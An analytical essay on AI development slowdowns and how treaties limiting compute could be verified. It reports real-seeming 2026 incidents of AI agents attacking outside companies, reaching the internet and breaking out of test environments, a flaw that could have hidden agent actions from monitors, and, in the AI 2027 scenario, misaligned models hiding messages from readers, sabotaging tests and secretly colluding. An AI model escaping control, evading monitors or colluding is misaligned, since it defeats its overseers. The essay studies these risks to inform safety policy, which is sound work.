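After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepared OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

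In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic disclosed its first pause. It had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and, for several weeks, stopped using its riskier training environments. A month earlier, it had disclosed three break-ins that occurred during such hacking tests.

OpenAI's next pause was much broader. On 20 September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training, evaluating or using its most capable models with tools. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and, on 1 October, resumed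 reinforcement learning and internal use of the models.

Outsiders could not confirm that the repairs had worked. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several other vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the ones affecting its main safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

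In late September, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI researchers had raised concerns.

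| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face | Some reinforcement learning, including the largest planned run | Two weeks, or until 28 August for the largest run | Resumed |
| Anthropic, summer | Apparently the break-ins during faulty tests | External hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Apparently over for the training environments |
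| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests and researchers' concerns | Public release | No end date | Successor on sale since 17 November |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; a stricter safety standard | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Still in force |

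OpenAI's September pause is the closest real counterpart to what OpenBrain's safety researchers ask for, because the company stopped using its best models as agents, even in-house. But OpenAI was responding to an obvious incident and had specific flaws to fix. Fixing them makes it harder for an AI to escape, whatever its goals, but doesn't remove its reasons for trying. If Agent-4 is misaligned, OpenBrain can't solve the problem by patching its software. It has to stop relying on Agent-4, its best researcher, without knowing when it will have a replacement.

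The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the one about Agent-4, since the concern was the model's own behaviour. But OpenAI's announced decision was about releasing the model to the public, whereas the danger in AI 2027 comes from using a model inside the company. A replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale on 17 November, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), about seven weeks after news of the shelving. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is the first public model OpenAI rates as "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, and OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters.

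The press played part of the role that the whistleblower plays in AI 2027. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. Its questions also led Google to disclose in September that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a test in May, KTVU reports. The companies announced most of their pauses themselves, but not always promptly. OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended internal use of a model designed for long tasks only after the suspension had ended. It also waited until 23 October to announce that training had resumed on 1 October, so to people outside the company, the September pause could have appeared to last twice as long as it did.

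A company can slow down without an incident forcing it to, as Anthropic did in November when it decided to delay pretraining. Amodei said the company wanted better security and alignment before it trained the next generation. Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and suspended new frontier releases, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). The decision whether to deploy a model fully in-house is very close to the one OpenBrain's committee faces, but Anthropic made it without evidence that the model was working against the company.

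The delay slows Anthropic's model development. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 other employees. But smaller-scale research continues, which Amodei admits will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic also waits only 14 days before using new models in its research, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN. He has said that Anthropic will extend the pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would test its willingness to slow down better than the original six weeks did, because Anthropic would have to give up a date it had already announced.

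These pauses are some evidence that AI 2027 is too pessimistic about companies' willingness to stop briefly, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused while they had close rivals. They are much weaker evidence about whether companies would pause for longer during a takeoff. OpenBrain is moving so fast when its committee votes that it would lose about a year and a half of normal algorithmic progress by pausing for even 11 days, as OpenAI did.

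## How much the slowdown slows progress and what it costs in lead

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain's committee votes to slow down in October 2027, when Agent-4 is making the company's algorithmic progress 70 times as fast as it would be without AI. Its replacement, Safer-1, starts at 20 times. This cuts OpenBrain's speed by more than two thirds, but the company still moves twice as fast as it did in June, when its researchers woke up every morning to another week's worth of progress.

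OpenBrain accepts the loss so that people can read its AI's reasoning. It builds Safer-1 on the early training of Agent-2 but leaves out the memory made of lists of numbers, so Safer-1 has to reason in English. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that the team has this reasoning paraphrased, which makes it hard for the model to hide messages in its choice of words. On large tasks, separate copies make the plan, explain it and carry it out. Safer-1 is still misaligned because its training rewards much the same behaviour as Agent-4's did, but it can't plot much without someone noticing.

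The researchers then use Safer-1 as a test subject, trying different training methods and reading its reasoning to see which parts of the written specification have taken hold. By January 2028, this produces Safer-2, which is readable and aligned. Safer-3 returns to a more advanced design like Agent-4's, so people can no longer follow its thinking, but Safer-2 can. Safer-3 designs Safer-4, which is superintelligent.

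| Date | OpenBrain, slowdown branch | DeepCent, slowdown branch | OpenBrain, race branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Agent-4 at 70 times, then Safer-1 at 20 | Two months behind | Keeps using Agent-4 |
| November 2027 | Share of world compute rises from 20% to 50% | Catching up | Superintelligent AI researcher; DeepCent three months behind |
| December 2027 | About level with DeepCent | About level with OpenBrain | Superintelligence |
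| January 2028 | Safer-2, about as capable as Agent-4 was in October | – | – |
| February 2028 | Safer-3 at 200 times | DeepCent-1 at 150 times | – |
| April 2028 | Safer-4, superintelligence | Close behind | – |

### A delay of about four months

With the slowdown, superintelligence arrives in April 2028 instead of December 2027. The takeoff lasts 13 months instead of nine, counting from the arrival of the superhuman coder in March 2027.

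OpenBrain spends about three of the four extra months regaining the capability it had before the slowdown, since Safer-2 only matches the Agent-4 of October. It then takes about three months to reach superintelligence, compared with about two in the race branch. This split is rough because the AI Futures Project dates events only to the month.

The vote slows OpenBrain only in comparison with the race branch. OpenBrain keeps doing AI research during these months, but it changes the goals of that research and which designs it will accept. AI systems still do most of the thinking and all of the coding. Even if its multiplier stayed at 20, OpenBrain would make five years of ordinary algorithmic progress in three months.

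The slowdown also happens only once. In February, Safer-3 still sees some risk of losing control of its successors, and thinks it could reduce that risk if it had time to be more cautious. The President decides to race anyway. In April, some of the alignment researchers beg for more time, but DeepCent is too close behind. OpenBrain has already used up its lead, so it has none left for a second slowdown at the point where people understand its AI least.

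### How long a two-month lead lasts

The AI Futures Project gives the month in which OpenBrain's lead runs out, but not a calculation behind it. The multipliers in *AI 2027* allow a rough check. The arithmetic below is not the AI Futures Project's, and it needs several assumptions:

- On 1 October 2027, DeepCent is exactly where OpenBrain was two months earlier.
- OpenBrain's multiplier was 25 throughout August and 50 throughout September.
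- OpenBrain switches to Safer-1 on 1 October and stays at 20.
- DeepCent repeats OpenBrain's progress two months late, with multipliers of 25 in October, 50 in November and 70 in December. This fits the figures for August, when DeepCent's multiplier was 10, the same as OpenBrain's in June.
- Both companies keep the benefit of everything they have learned, and neither steals from the other or sabotages it.

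At a multiplier of 25, one month produces 25 months of human-pace progress. OpenBrain's lead on 1 October is therefore 25 + 50 = 75 months of human-pace progress, or a little over six years.

| Month | OpenBrain's progress | DeepCent's progress | Lead at the end of the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | 20 months | 25 months | 70 months |
| November | 20 months | 50 months | 40 months |
| December | 20 months | 70 months | None; it runs out around 25 December |

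The lead lasts about 2.8 months. This agrees with the slowdown branch, in which the two companies have similar AI in December.

Under these assumptions, if OpenBrain had stopped its research completely, DeepCent would have caught up in exactly two months. This is true however fast progress is, because a rival two months behind needs two months to cover the same ground. Working at 20 times human pace instead of stopping gives OpenBrain less than four extra weeks before DeepCent catches up, but it also gives the company about 56 months of human-pace progress to use in making its AI safer.

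Whether and when DeepCent catches up depends mostly on how fast its multiplier grows. If the multiplier stayed at 10, DeepCent would never catch up with a rival at 20. At a constant 25, it would need 75 / (25 − 20) = 15 months, and at a constant 50, it would need two and a half. The AI Futures Project gives DeepCent a multiplier of 10 in August and 150 in February, but no values for the months between. If the multiplier grew exponentially between those dates, DeepCent would catch up in early January.

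Some details of the story would make the lead last longer. In their notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that American cyberattacks, and DeepCent's precautions against them, slow DeepCent by about 25%. If the multipliers assumed above don't already include this loss, OpenBrain is still about 26 months of human-pace progress ahead at the end of December. Safer-1 also keeps improving. If OpenBrain's multiplier rises to 30 in November and 45 in December, on its way back to 70 in January, OpenBrain still leads by 25 months at the end of the year.

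On the other hand, OpenBrain can't use everything it has learned. It has given up the kind of memory that made Agent-4's thinking so efficient, and its lead in methods it no longer dares to use helps it little. Safer-1's multiplier of 20 falls between those of OpenBrain's AI in June (10) and August (25). DeepCent in October is about where OpenBrain was at the start of August. Most of OpenBrain's lead in the AI each company is actually using therefore disappears on the day it switches to Safer-1. December is a reasonable date given these opposing effects, but the published figures would also fit a date a month or more earlier or later.

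### Buying the lead back with compute

In November, OpenBrain's leaders see the gap closing and look for a way to protect their position. The President shuts down the AGI projects of the five leading American competitors under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The government then sells most of the competitors' compute to OpenBrain.

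OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent has about 10%. The United States as a whole has about 70%, but Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that OpenBrain doesn't get the other 20% because it is too scattered, too hard to secure or already in critical use. The extra chips matter more than they would have a few years earlier because, by December, AI systems do all the research on both sides, so brilliant human researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of compute.

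The competitors agree to this because their leaders get a place in the combined project. The companies also accept token payments and don't sue. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that the plan would otherwise be very difficult politically and legally. The enlarged Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. It controls half of the world's AI compute, and some of its members fantasise about taking over the world. The AI Futures Project thinks the committee could plausibly either give up its power eventually or keep it. One downside of the slowdown is therefore a much greater concentration of power at home, which OpenBrain might have avoided with a longer initial lead.

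OpenBrain regains only part of its lead. With a progress multiplier of 200 to DeepCent's 150, it gains 50 months of human-pace progress on DeepCent every month, but DeepCent makes that much progress in ten days. If both companies kept up these speeds from mid-February to mid-April, OpenBrain would be about 20 days ahead when it reached superintelligence, down from two months at the start of October.

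Sabotage could make OpenBrain's lead longer. By February, American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40%, and it isn't clear whether DeepCent's multiplier of 150 already accounts for the attacks. If it doesn't, the real multiplier is 90, and DeepCent is about two and a half months behind after two months. The researchers who ask for more time in April would then have a stronger case than OpenBrain admits. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the multipliers highly uncertain.

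DeepCent doesn't slow down. Its leaders know what happened with Agent-4 and suspect that their own model is misaligned too, but they can't accept a design that reduces performance. They want a quick fix and a set of tests that would show whether it had failed. Hundreds of experts claim to have such a fix. DeepCent has very little expertise in alignment and picks a method that everyone in the room finds promising, but it doesn't work. OpenBrain's slowdown makes its own AI safer but also lets DeepCent catch up with a misaligned one.

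### The lead as a safety margin

Aschenbrenner had already proposed in *Situational Awareness* that a developer comfortably ahead of its rivals could treat its lead as a safety margin and use some of it to work on alignment. OpenBrain does this in the slowdown branch, but its lead is so small that it has to use all of it.

A longer lead would help a great deal. Suppose DeepCent were six months behind on 1 October instead of two, and repeated OpenBrain's progress from April onwards. If OpenBrain's multiplier stayed at 4 in April and May and at 10 in June and July, its lead would be 103 months of human-pace progress. That is only about a third more than the two-month lead, but it would last seven or eight months if OpenBrain worked at 20 times human pace. This is because DeepCent would start with an AI that speeds up its research by a factor of 4 instead of 25, so at first it would fall further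 behind.

This is a good argument for Aschenbrenner's emphasis on security. The theft of Agent-2 was a large part of why OpenBrain's lead shrank from six months to two. By this calculation, OpenBrain would have had about five more months to work on alignment if it had kept its six-month lead.

When a company uses its lead also matters. If AI doubles the pace of research, a month's delay allows about two months of human-pace work. With Safer-1, it allows 20 months. This is a reason to save the lead until AI can do much of the alignment research, but a rival can steal the lead before the company uses it. A late slowdown also gives people no more time to think than an early one of the same length, while the AI they are trying to understand is more capable and possibly better at deceiving them.

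A lead also provides no safety unless the company is willing to use it to slow down. The AI Futures Project says that Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown branch. In a note, however, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that most people they have talked to at leading AI companies don't expect to need a slowdown. They expect something closer to the race branch, but with AI that is aligned from the start. These were private conversations with an unstated number of people, so they are weak evidence of what the companies would do, especially if clear signs of misalignment appeared. By 2026, the AI Futures Project was more pessimistic, writing in *AI 2040* that it did not expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down voluntarily to reduce the risk of extinction.

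### Whether three months could be enough

Max Harms, who wrote MIRI's review of *AI 2027*, objected that the slowdown branch needs "wildly optimistic miracles". The AI Futures Project concedes much of this, saying that the branch needs luck, rude awakenings, intense technical work and virtuous people winning power struggles, as well as optimistic assumptions about technical alignment. It presents the branch only as its best guess at how humanity could muddle through.

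The boldest assumption is that OpenBrain learns to align its AI by January. At 20 times human pace, the three months from October contain five years of work, or closer to eight if Safer-1 improves along the way, which makes the date seem less absurd. But the multiplier measures algorithmic progress, and alignment may not speed up as much. Researchers can usually tell fairly quickly whether a new training algorithm works, while a bad alignment method can produce an AI that behaves well in every test.

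In Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes on the race branch, OpenBrain has about ten alignment researchers and many copies of Agent-3 that can rapidly write code for experiments. Progress still depends on human judgement, because the researchers can't trust Agent-3 to tell a good solution from one that only looks good. In the slowdown branch, hundreds more experts eventually join the project, and Safer-1's readable reasoning gives them better evidence to work with, which should help considerably. But the experts still have to read and argue about the results at human speed, and they have only three months to do it.

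OpenBrain also takes a large risk in building Safer-1. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, it uses Agent-4 to help train the model, because people working without AI would have little chance of keeping up and the company thinks it can keep Agent-4 under control. Agent-4 had planned to control its successor, and Safer-1 is meant to replace Agent-4. OpenBrain's plan can still succeed if people really can read Safer-1's thoughts, but the company loses its main protection if Agent-4 finds a way to make dishonest reasoning look honest.

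The safer design must also catch up quickly. If OpenBrain were still progressing at 20 times the human pace in February while DeepCent was at 150 times, it would fall behind by almost 11 years of human-pace progress every month, and it could not plausibly buy enough chips to make up for that. The branch therefore assumes that readable reasoning slows research a lot for a few weeks and then hardly at all. This is possible, since Safer-2 can help design and check a less readable successor, but OpenBrain then has to trust a chain of AI systems, each checking the next.

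By April, humans can no longer supervise the chain. Almost half a million copies of Safer-4 are working at 40 times human speed, and AI systems have written most of the tests and arguments that are supposed to show it is safe. The alignment team disagrees about whether it is, and if they have made a mistake, they won't find out until it is too late.

Alignment work is also very fast in the race branch, where Agent-4 needs only about a month to build Agent-5 and make it loyal. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the task is easier for Agent-4 than for people, because it is better at AI research and can build copies of itself into its successor. These are real advantages, but someone who doubts that anyone could solve alignment in a few weeks has reason to doubt this part of the race branch too. An AI that couldn't be sure of its successor's loyalty might delay building one.

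Harms's description seems fair for the slowdown branch as a whole, because so many uncertain steps have to succeed in a row. It is a weaker objection to the committee's vote to slow down. In the race branch, the committee keeps its lead and almost everyone dies, so even a small chance of success would be a good reason to slow down. The objection is stronger against any company that treats the slowdown branch as its plan.

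### Ten years instead of four months

Plan A delays AI from around 2030 to 2040, about 30 times as long as the delay in the slowdown branch. For much of that time, AI stays close to the ability of top human experts. Larsen told Axios that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year. The slowdown branch's takeoff takes 13 months, which is much closer to a single year than to a decade.

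A long hold at this level would allow much more time for alignment research than OpenBrain's three months. AI as good as top experts could do a great deal of that research, and people would have years to examine the results before anyone built a system they couldn't understand. They could also discover that a method had failed and start again, which OpenBrain has no time to do in April 2028.

No developer could have a long enough lead for such a delay. If a two-month lead allows a two-month stop, a ten-year stop would require a lead of about ten years, far more than the 6 to 12 months Amodei estimates the United States has over China. Plan A therefore relies on an agreement between the United States and China in 2029 instead of using a lead as a safety margin. After the agreement, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The leading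 company loses its whole lead, as OpenBrain does, but the agreement keeps its rivals from racing ahead.

The AI Futures Project doesn't expect governments to adopt Plan A, but it tries to predict what would happen if they did. Even in the scenario, governments carry it out imperfectly and barely in time.

The dates in Plan A may also be too late. The AI Futures Project chose them because a concrete scenario needs a concrete timeline. In July 2026 it said it wanted something like the plan to begin soon, since nobody knew how much time was left. If the project's November forecast is right and nobody slows progress before then, an agreement in 2029 would come about two years after AI surpasses human researchers.

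## Whether outsiders could detect a slowdown or a breach of one

An agreement like Plan A's needs *verification*, a way for each party to check that the other is keeping its side. Outsiders might see little sign of a slowdown. In the slowdown branch of AI 2027, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress falls from 70 times human pace to 20 when it replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, but the company keeps the same data centres busy, so DeepCent couldn't tell from satellite pictures that its rival had slowed down. Outsiders had a similar problem in 2026, when they learned that OpenAI's September pause was over only because the company announced it three weeks later.

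Some slowdowns are easier to check than others. An inspector who could see how Anthropic was using its largest groups of chips could confirm that it had delayed pretraining its next model, as it promised in November. It would be much harder to confirm that staff were waiting 14 days before using a new model for research on making later models more capable. They could be running the same model on the same chips for other reasons, so the inspector would need the company's internal records.

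### What there is to detect

A country could break a limit on AI development by running a hidden data centre or by doing forbidden research in a known one. It could also obey a limit on compute but make the limit obsolete by finding better algorithms.

Large data centres are hard to hide. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander points out that most AI chips are in giant complexes that use entire power plants' worth of electricity. Only a few companies design or make these chips, so investigators can also trace them through sales records. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that it is possible, now or soon, to verify how much compute a developer has, roughly where it is, and how it is divided between training and running models.

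Once AI systems do the research, distinguishing between training a model and running a finished one (*inference*) reveals less about that research. A copy that fixes a customer's website and a copy that fixes the training code for the next model are both doing inference, possibly on the same chip. Training is easier to recognise because it repeatedly changes the model's weights, and large training runs need many chips that constantly exchange data. Inspectors who could only distinguish training from inference might catch a forbidden training run but miss many automated researchers. To find those researchers, inspectors would need to know what each copy was working on, but the requests containing that information may also contain customers' private data or the company's trade secrets.

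In Dean's forecast for late 2027, the leading company uses 6% of its compute to run AI researchers and 13% to serve customers. If it quietly moved all the customer compute to running AI researchers, it could run about three times as many without new chips. The extra researchers would still have to share the compute for experiments, which is 35% of the total. Many of those experiments involve training models, so inspectors would have a better chance of noticing them than of noticing the extra researchers.

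If Erdil and Barnett are right that experiments are the scarce input, limiting experiments would slow research a great deal, even if nobody could count the researchers. But if good researchers need only a few experiments, takeoff could be faster and easier to conceal.

In a July interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Kokotajlo suggested limiting how companies divide their compute, for example by requiring that 80% go to customers and 20% to research and development (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Under such a rule, inspectors wouldn't have to judge whether any particular experiment was dangerous, but they would have to know which requests really came from customers.

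### The four options in AI 2027

In December 2027 of the slowdown branch, OpenBrain and DeepCent have similar AI, and Chinese leaders want both countries to slow down. The AI Futures Project describes four ways each country could check on the other.

| Method | How it works | Authors' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Spies, hackers and satellites look for large training runs | The most vulnerable, because a country might keep a hidden run secret |
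| Switching chips off | Inspectors confirm that AI chips are not running | The most reliable, but extremely costly |
| Hardware-enabled mechanisms | Each country registers its advanced chips, and devices attached to them report what they are doing | Probably workable with joint design, supervised installation and regular inspections |
| AI-based lie detection | Officials answer questions about whether their country is cheating | Perhaps possible with advanced AI, but politicians would resist it |

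China spies successfully earlier in the story, when it steals Agent-2 and has an agent inside OpenBrain. By December, both companies have extreme security and neither country can gain much by hacking the other. The security that prevents a rival from stealing a model also prevents it from seeing whether the developer has slowed down, so intelligence agencies learn the least when the two governments' need for information is greatest.

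Switching chips off is reliable because inspectors only have to confirm that the chips are off. They don't need to distinguish research from customer service, since both stop, but stopping both also makes this approach very expensive.

A hardware-enabled mechanism would let the chips keep running. In the scenario's version, a secure box encloses the chip and a monitoring device, which checks that the chip follows the agreed rules. Inspectors regularly look for signs of tampering. The AI systems in the story seem confident that such a scheme could work, but their confidence is weak evidence because in December 2027 neither country has an advanced AI that it knows to be aligned.

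The governments adopt none of the four options. Neither wants to be seen as giving in, and neither believes its engineers' assurances that the checks would expose cheating. The United States instead tightens its export controls and requires location tracking and other monitoring hardware on all chips.

The two countries sign a treaty in July 2028, after both have superintelligence. They convert their chip factories to make tamper-evident chips that can run only AI systems that comply with the treaty. Both countries replace their old chips gradually and on a similar schedule, so that neither can gain by backing out halfway. They don't have to find every old chip, because the new AI is designed to enforce the treaty. Once most chips run it, a country that wanted to break the treaty would first have to win something like a civil war against its own AI systems.

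Two months after work begins, the new chips are still a minority. More seriously, people accept the verification scheme largely because their AI systems argue convincingly for it, and China's system, DeepCent-2, is misaligned. It has secretly agreed to different terms with the American AI, and the public treaty is a decoy.

An earlier episode shows how checks can fail even when both sides partly cooperate. In June 2028, American diplomats tell China that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer a series of tests. The Chinese use older models to build and run the tests in their own data centres, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, since it has effectively been in charge of security at those data centres. An accurate count of China's chips wouldn't help settle this disagreement, because it wouldn't show whether DeepCent-2 is aligned.

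### Whether a small hidden site could keep up

Every option except lie detection could miss a small hidden data centre. The AI Futures Project expects each country to assume that the other has some of these, and considers this tolerable because compute limits the speed of AI research. In its example, a site with 5% of the pre-agreement compute does research about 5% as fast.

Suppose the hidden site's automated researchers would make progress at 20 times the human pace if they had all the earlier compute. With 5% of it, they would make 20 × 0.05 = 1 year of human-pace progress per year. Despite its superb workforce, the site would get no more done than an ordinary AI company of 2024 with a full supply of chips.

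The proportional rule may underestimate how fast a hidden site could work. In their own takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work at 40% of their old pace, and that having 30 times as many researchers would triple a company's pace. If both relationships are power laws, having a twentieth of the compute cuts the site's speed to about 30% of full speed, and having a twentieth of the researchers cuts the remaining speed to about 38% of its value. The site then works at about 12% of full speed instead of 5%.

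The table applies both rules to AI 2027's race branch, in which OpenBrain takes nine months to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, including three months to get there from Agent-4. The results are rough calculations from the scenario's figures, not AI 2027's own estimates. They assume that OpenBrain's compute is the full supply and that the hidden site never gets more chips. The 1.5% in the lower rows is the share of existing chips that Plan A says investigators might fail to find.

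| Compute hidden | Rule | Human-pace progress per year with a 20-fold workforce | Time from superhuman coder to superintelligence | Time from Agent-4 to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Proportional | 1 year | 15 years | 5 years |
| 5% | Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses | 2.3 years | 6.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1.5% | Proportional | 0.3 years | 50 years | 17 years |
| 1.5% | Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses | 1 year | 15 years | 5 years |

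A covert project is AI development on compute hidden from the other parties. How long it takes depends about as much on the capability of the AI it starts with as on the number of hidden chips. A project that starts with Agent-4 needs a third of the time of one that starts with a superhuman coder. Inspections can therefore be less reliable if countries sign an agreement before they have automated AI research.

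A hidden site might also progress faster than the table suggests because it wouldn't spend compute on serving customers. In late 2027, the leading company in Dean's scenario spends 41% of its compute on running AI researchers and their experiments, so a site with 5% of the company's total compute could devote up to an eighth as much to this work. In practice it would have less, because it would also have to train its models.

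Whether the hidden site can keep up also depends on what the monitored data centres are allowed to do. If they have the other 95% of the compute and can use the same 20-fold workforce, they make 19 times as much progress as the hidden site. If they are all switched off, the hidden site takes the lead by continuing to work. At human pace, it would take ten years to make the algorithmic progress that Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to make in one.

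The AI Futures Project thinks hidden sites would do little harm while monitored research continued, but after a long shutdown they would favour whichever country was better at smuggling and spying. Each chip that inspectors miss therefore matters more under a complete halt, even though a halt is the easiest rule to inspect.

### Checking what declared chips do

Some checks need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Checking a chip's location remotely would need newly made chips or an extra processor beside each existing one. One such check would time how quickly the chip replies to a signal. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within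 one millisecond can't be more than 150 kilometres away.

Establishing what the chips are doing takes more equipment. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, describes a design that uses devices on the data centre's network to record its traffic. The operator also commits in advance to a record of its computations, so it can't rewrite the record later. Inspectors pick random entries and repeat those computations on separate machines with no outside connection. They could trace each run of the model to particular hardware and a particular time. The design is meant to distinguish training from inference and to show whether a data centre is using only approved models for permitted purposes.

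Checking a random sample keeps the work manageable. If 1% of the records were false, repeating 300 chosen at random would expose at least one false record about 95% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. Repeating an answer also takes little data, because the text behind a million tokens fits into about two megabytes. Supporters of this approach think any large training run would exceed the limits on data or compute by a factor of at least a million, so it should be hard to mistake for ordinary use of a model.

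The same model can produce slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors have to decide how large a mismatch to accept. The monitoring equipment could also have flaws, which is one reason researchers propose several independent kinds of check, some built into the chips and others outside them. Isolated machines could examine requests without revealing them to a rival government, but somebody still has to define which requests count as forbidden research. This is difficult because an engineer who asks a model to make some code run faster might be working on a bank's website or on the next frontier model.

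Another approach is to alter a data centre so that it can run models but not train them. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* expresses hope that more people will develop equipment for such conversions, work that is only partly under way, and methods for auditing AI without exposing private data. A conversion would stop experiments that involve training, but the automated researchers could still write code and plan experiments for another site to run.

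### MIRI's draft agreement and limits on research

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and their MIRI colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances, possibly for decades. Their draft limits the compute that a developer may use to train a model.

| Compute used for training | Rule |
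|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

These limits are strict by current standards. Developers used about four to five times as much compute as the upper limit allows to train DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models anyone can download. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and too high a limit could be disastrous.

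The authors argue that verification is practical because frontier AI development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The coalition would find these chips using supply-chain records, mandatory reports, intelligence, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, then move them into monitored facilities.

The limits become less effective as algorithms improve. At Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year, four years of progress would let developers achieve with 10²² FLOP what now takes 10²⁴. Training runs that nobody has to report would then be as productive as the largest ones the agreement now allows. With a progress multiplier of 20, that progress would take less than three months. A cap on training compute therefore can't contain an intelligence explosion for long if the automated researchers keep working below it.

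For this reason, the draft also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A country can't confirm compliance with this rule by counting chips, since a researcher can work out a better algorithm with pen and paper. Scher and colleagues would rely on legal prohibitions, interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. Article IX of a related draft treaty, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers how to verify research restrictions. It requires inspectors to report what they learn to an executive council while keeping as much sensitive information confidential as possible.

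These methods are likely to be better at exposing a large programme than a small one. A programme with hundreds of researchers gives inspectors many people to interview, any of whom might come forward. An automated programme might have only a handful of human staff, and the AIs doing the research won't necessarily report a breach. But a new algorithm is of limited use until someone tests it at scale, which requires chips that inspectors can count. The limits on research and on compute support each other, and the research limits would be much weaker alone.

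In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Scher acknowledged that harmless AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work and that some verification methods may not be feasible. He and his coauthors also accept in their paper that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They thought their proposal would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective. If AI has advanced at the usual rate, each permitted training run is now about three times as productive as it was when the paper was published a year ago.

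### Plan A's estimates

Plan A would also bring nearly all AI chips into data centres that both American and Chinese auditors could enter, but it would let research continue at a controlled pace. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records and move them to licensed sites. Each country could then see what the other's companies were doing.

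| Question | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| How many existing chips could investigators find? | 98.5% | Astral Codex Ten |
| How much AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare? | About 99% | Rodriguez and Cox |
| How long would the monitoring technology take to prepare? | 1 to 2 years | Astral Codex Ten |
| What would the first monitoring hardware cost? | Single-digit billions of dollars | Rodriguez and Cox |
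| How much would monitoring add to the cost of a new data centre? | Perhaps 0.1% to 1% | Rodriguez and Cox |
| How long would a covert project with the missing 1.5% need to gain a decisive advantage? | More than a decade | Astral Codex Ten |

All these figures come from people close to the proposal. Kokotajlo is one of its authors, and Alexander wrote some of its text and has recommended grants to organisations building the monitoring technology. The estimate of more than a decade roughly fits the table of hidden sites above, where a site with 1.5% of the compute takes 5 to 50 years to reach superintelligence. But that range is wide, and its lower end is much shorter than the authors would like. Members of the Plan A team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing it and remain substantially uncertain.

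The preparation time is a more immediate problem than the cost. In AI 2027, the takeoff takes 9 months in one branch and 13 in the other, so governments that began preparing when it started might not have the monitoring ready until it was over. If they began in December 2026, they would have it ready between December 2027 and December 2028. IFP recommends that the United States use its official dialogue with China on AI to prepare verification measures. This makes sense even for a government that has not decided whether it wants an agreement, because it can leave the equipment unused.

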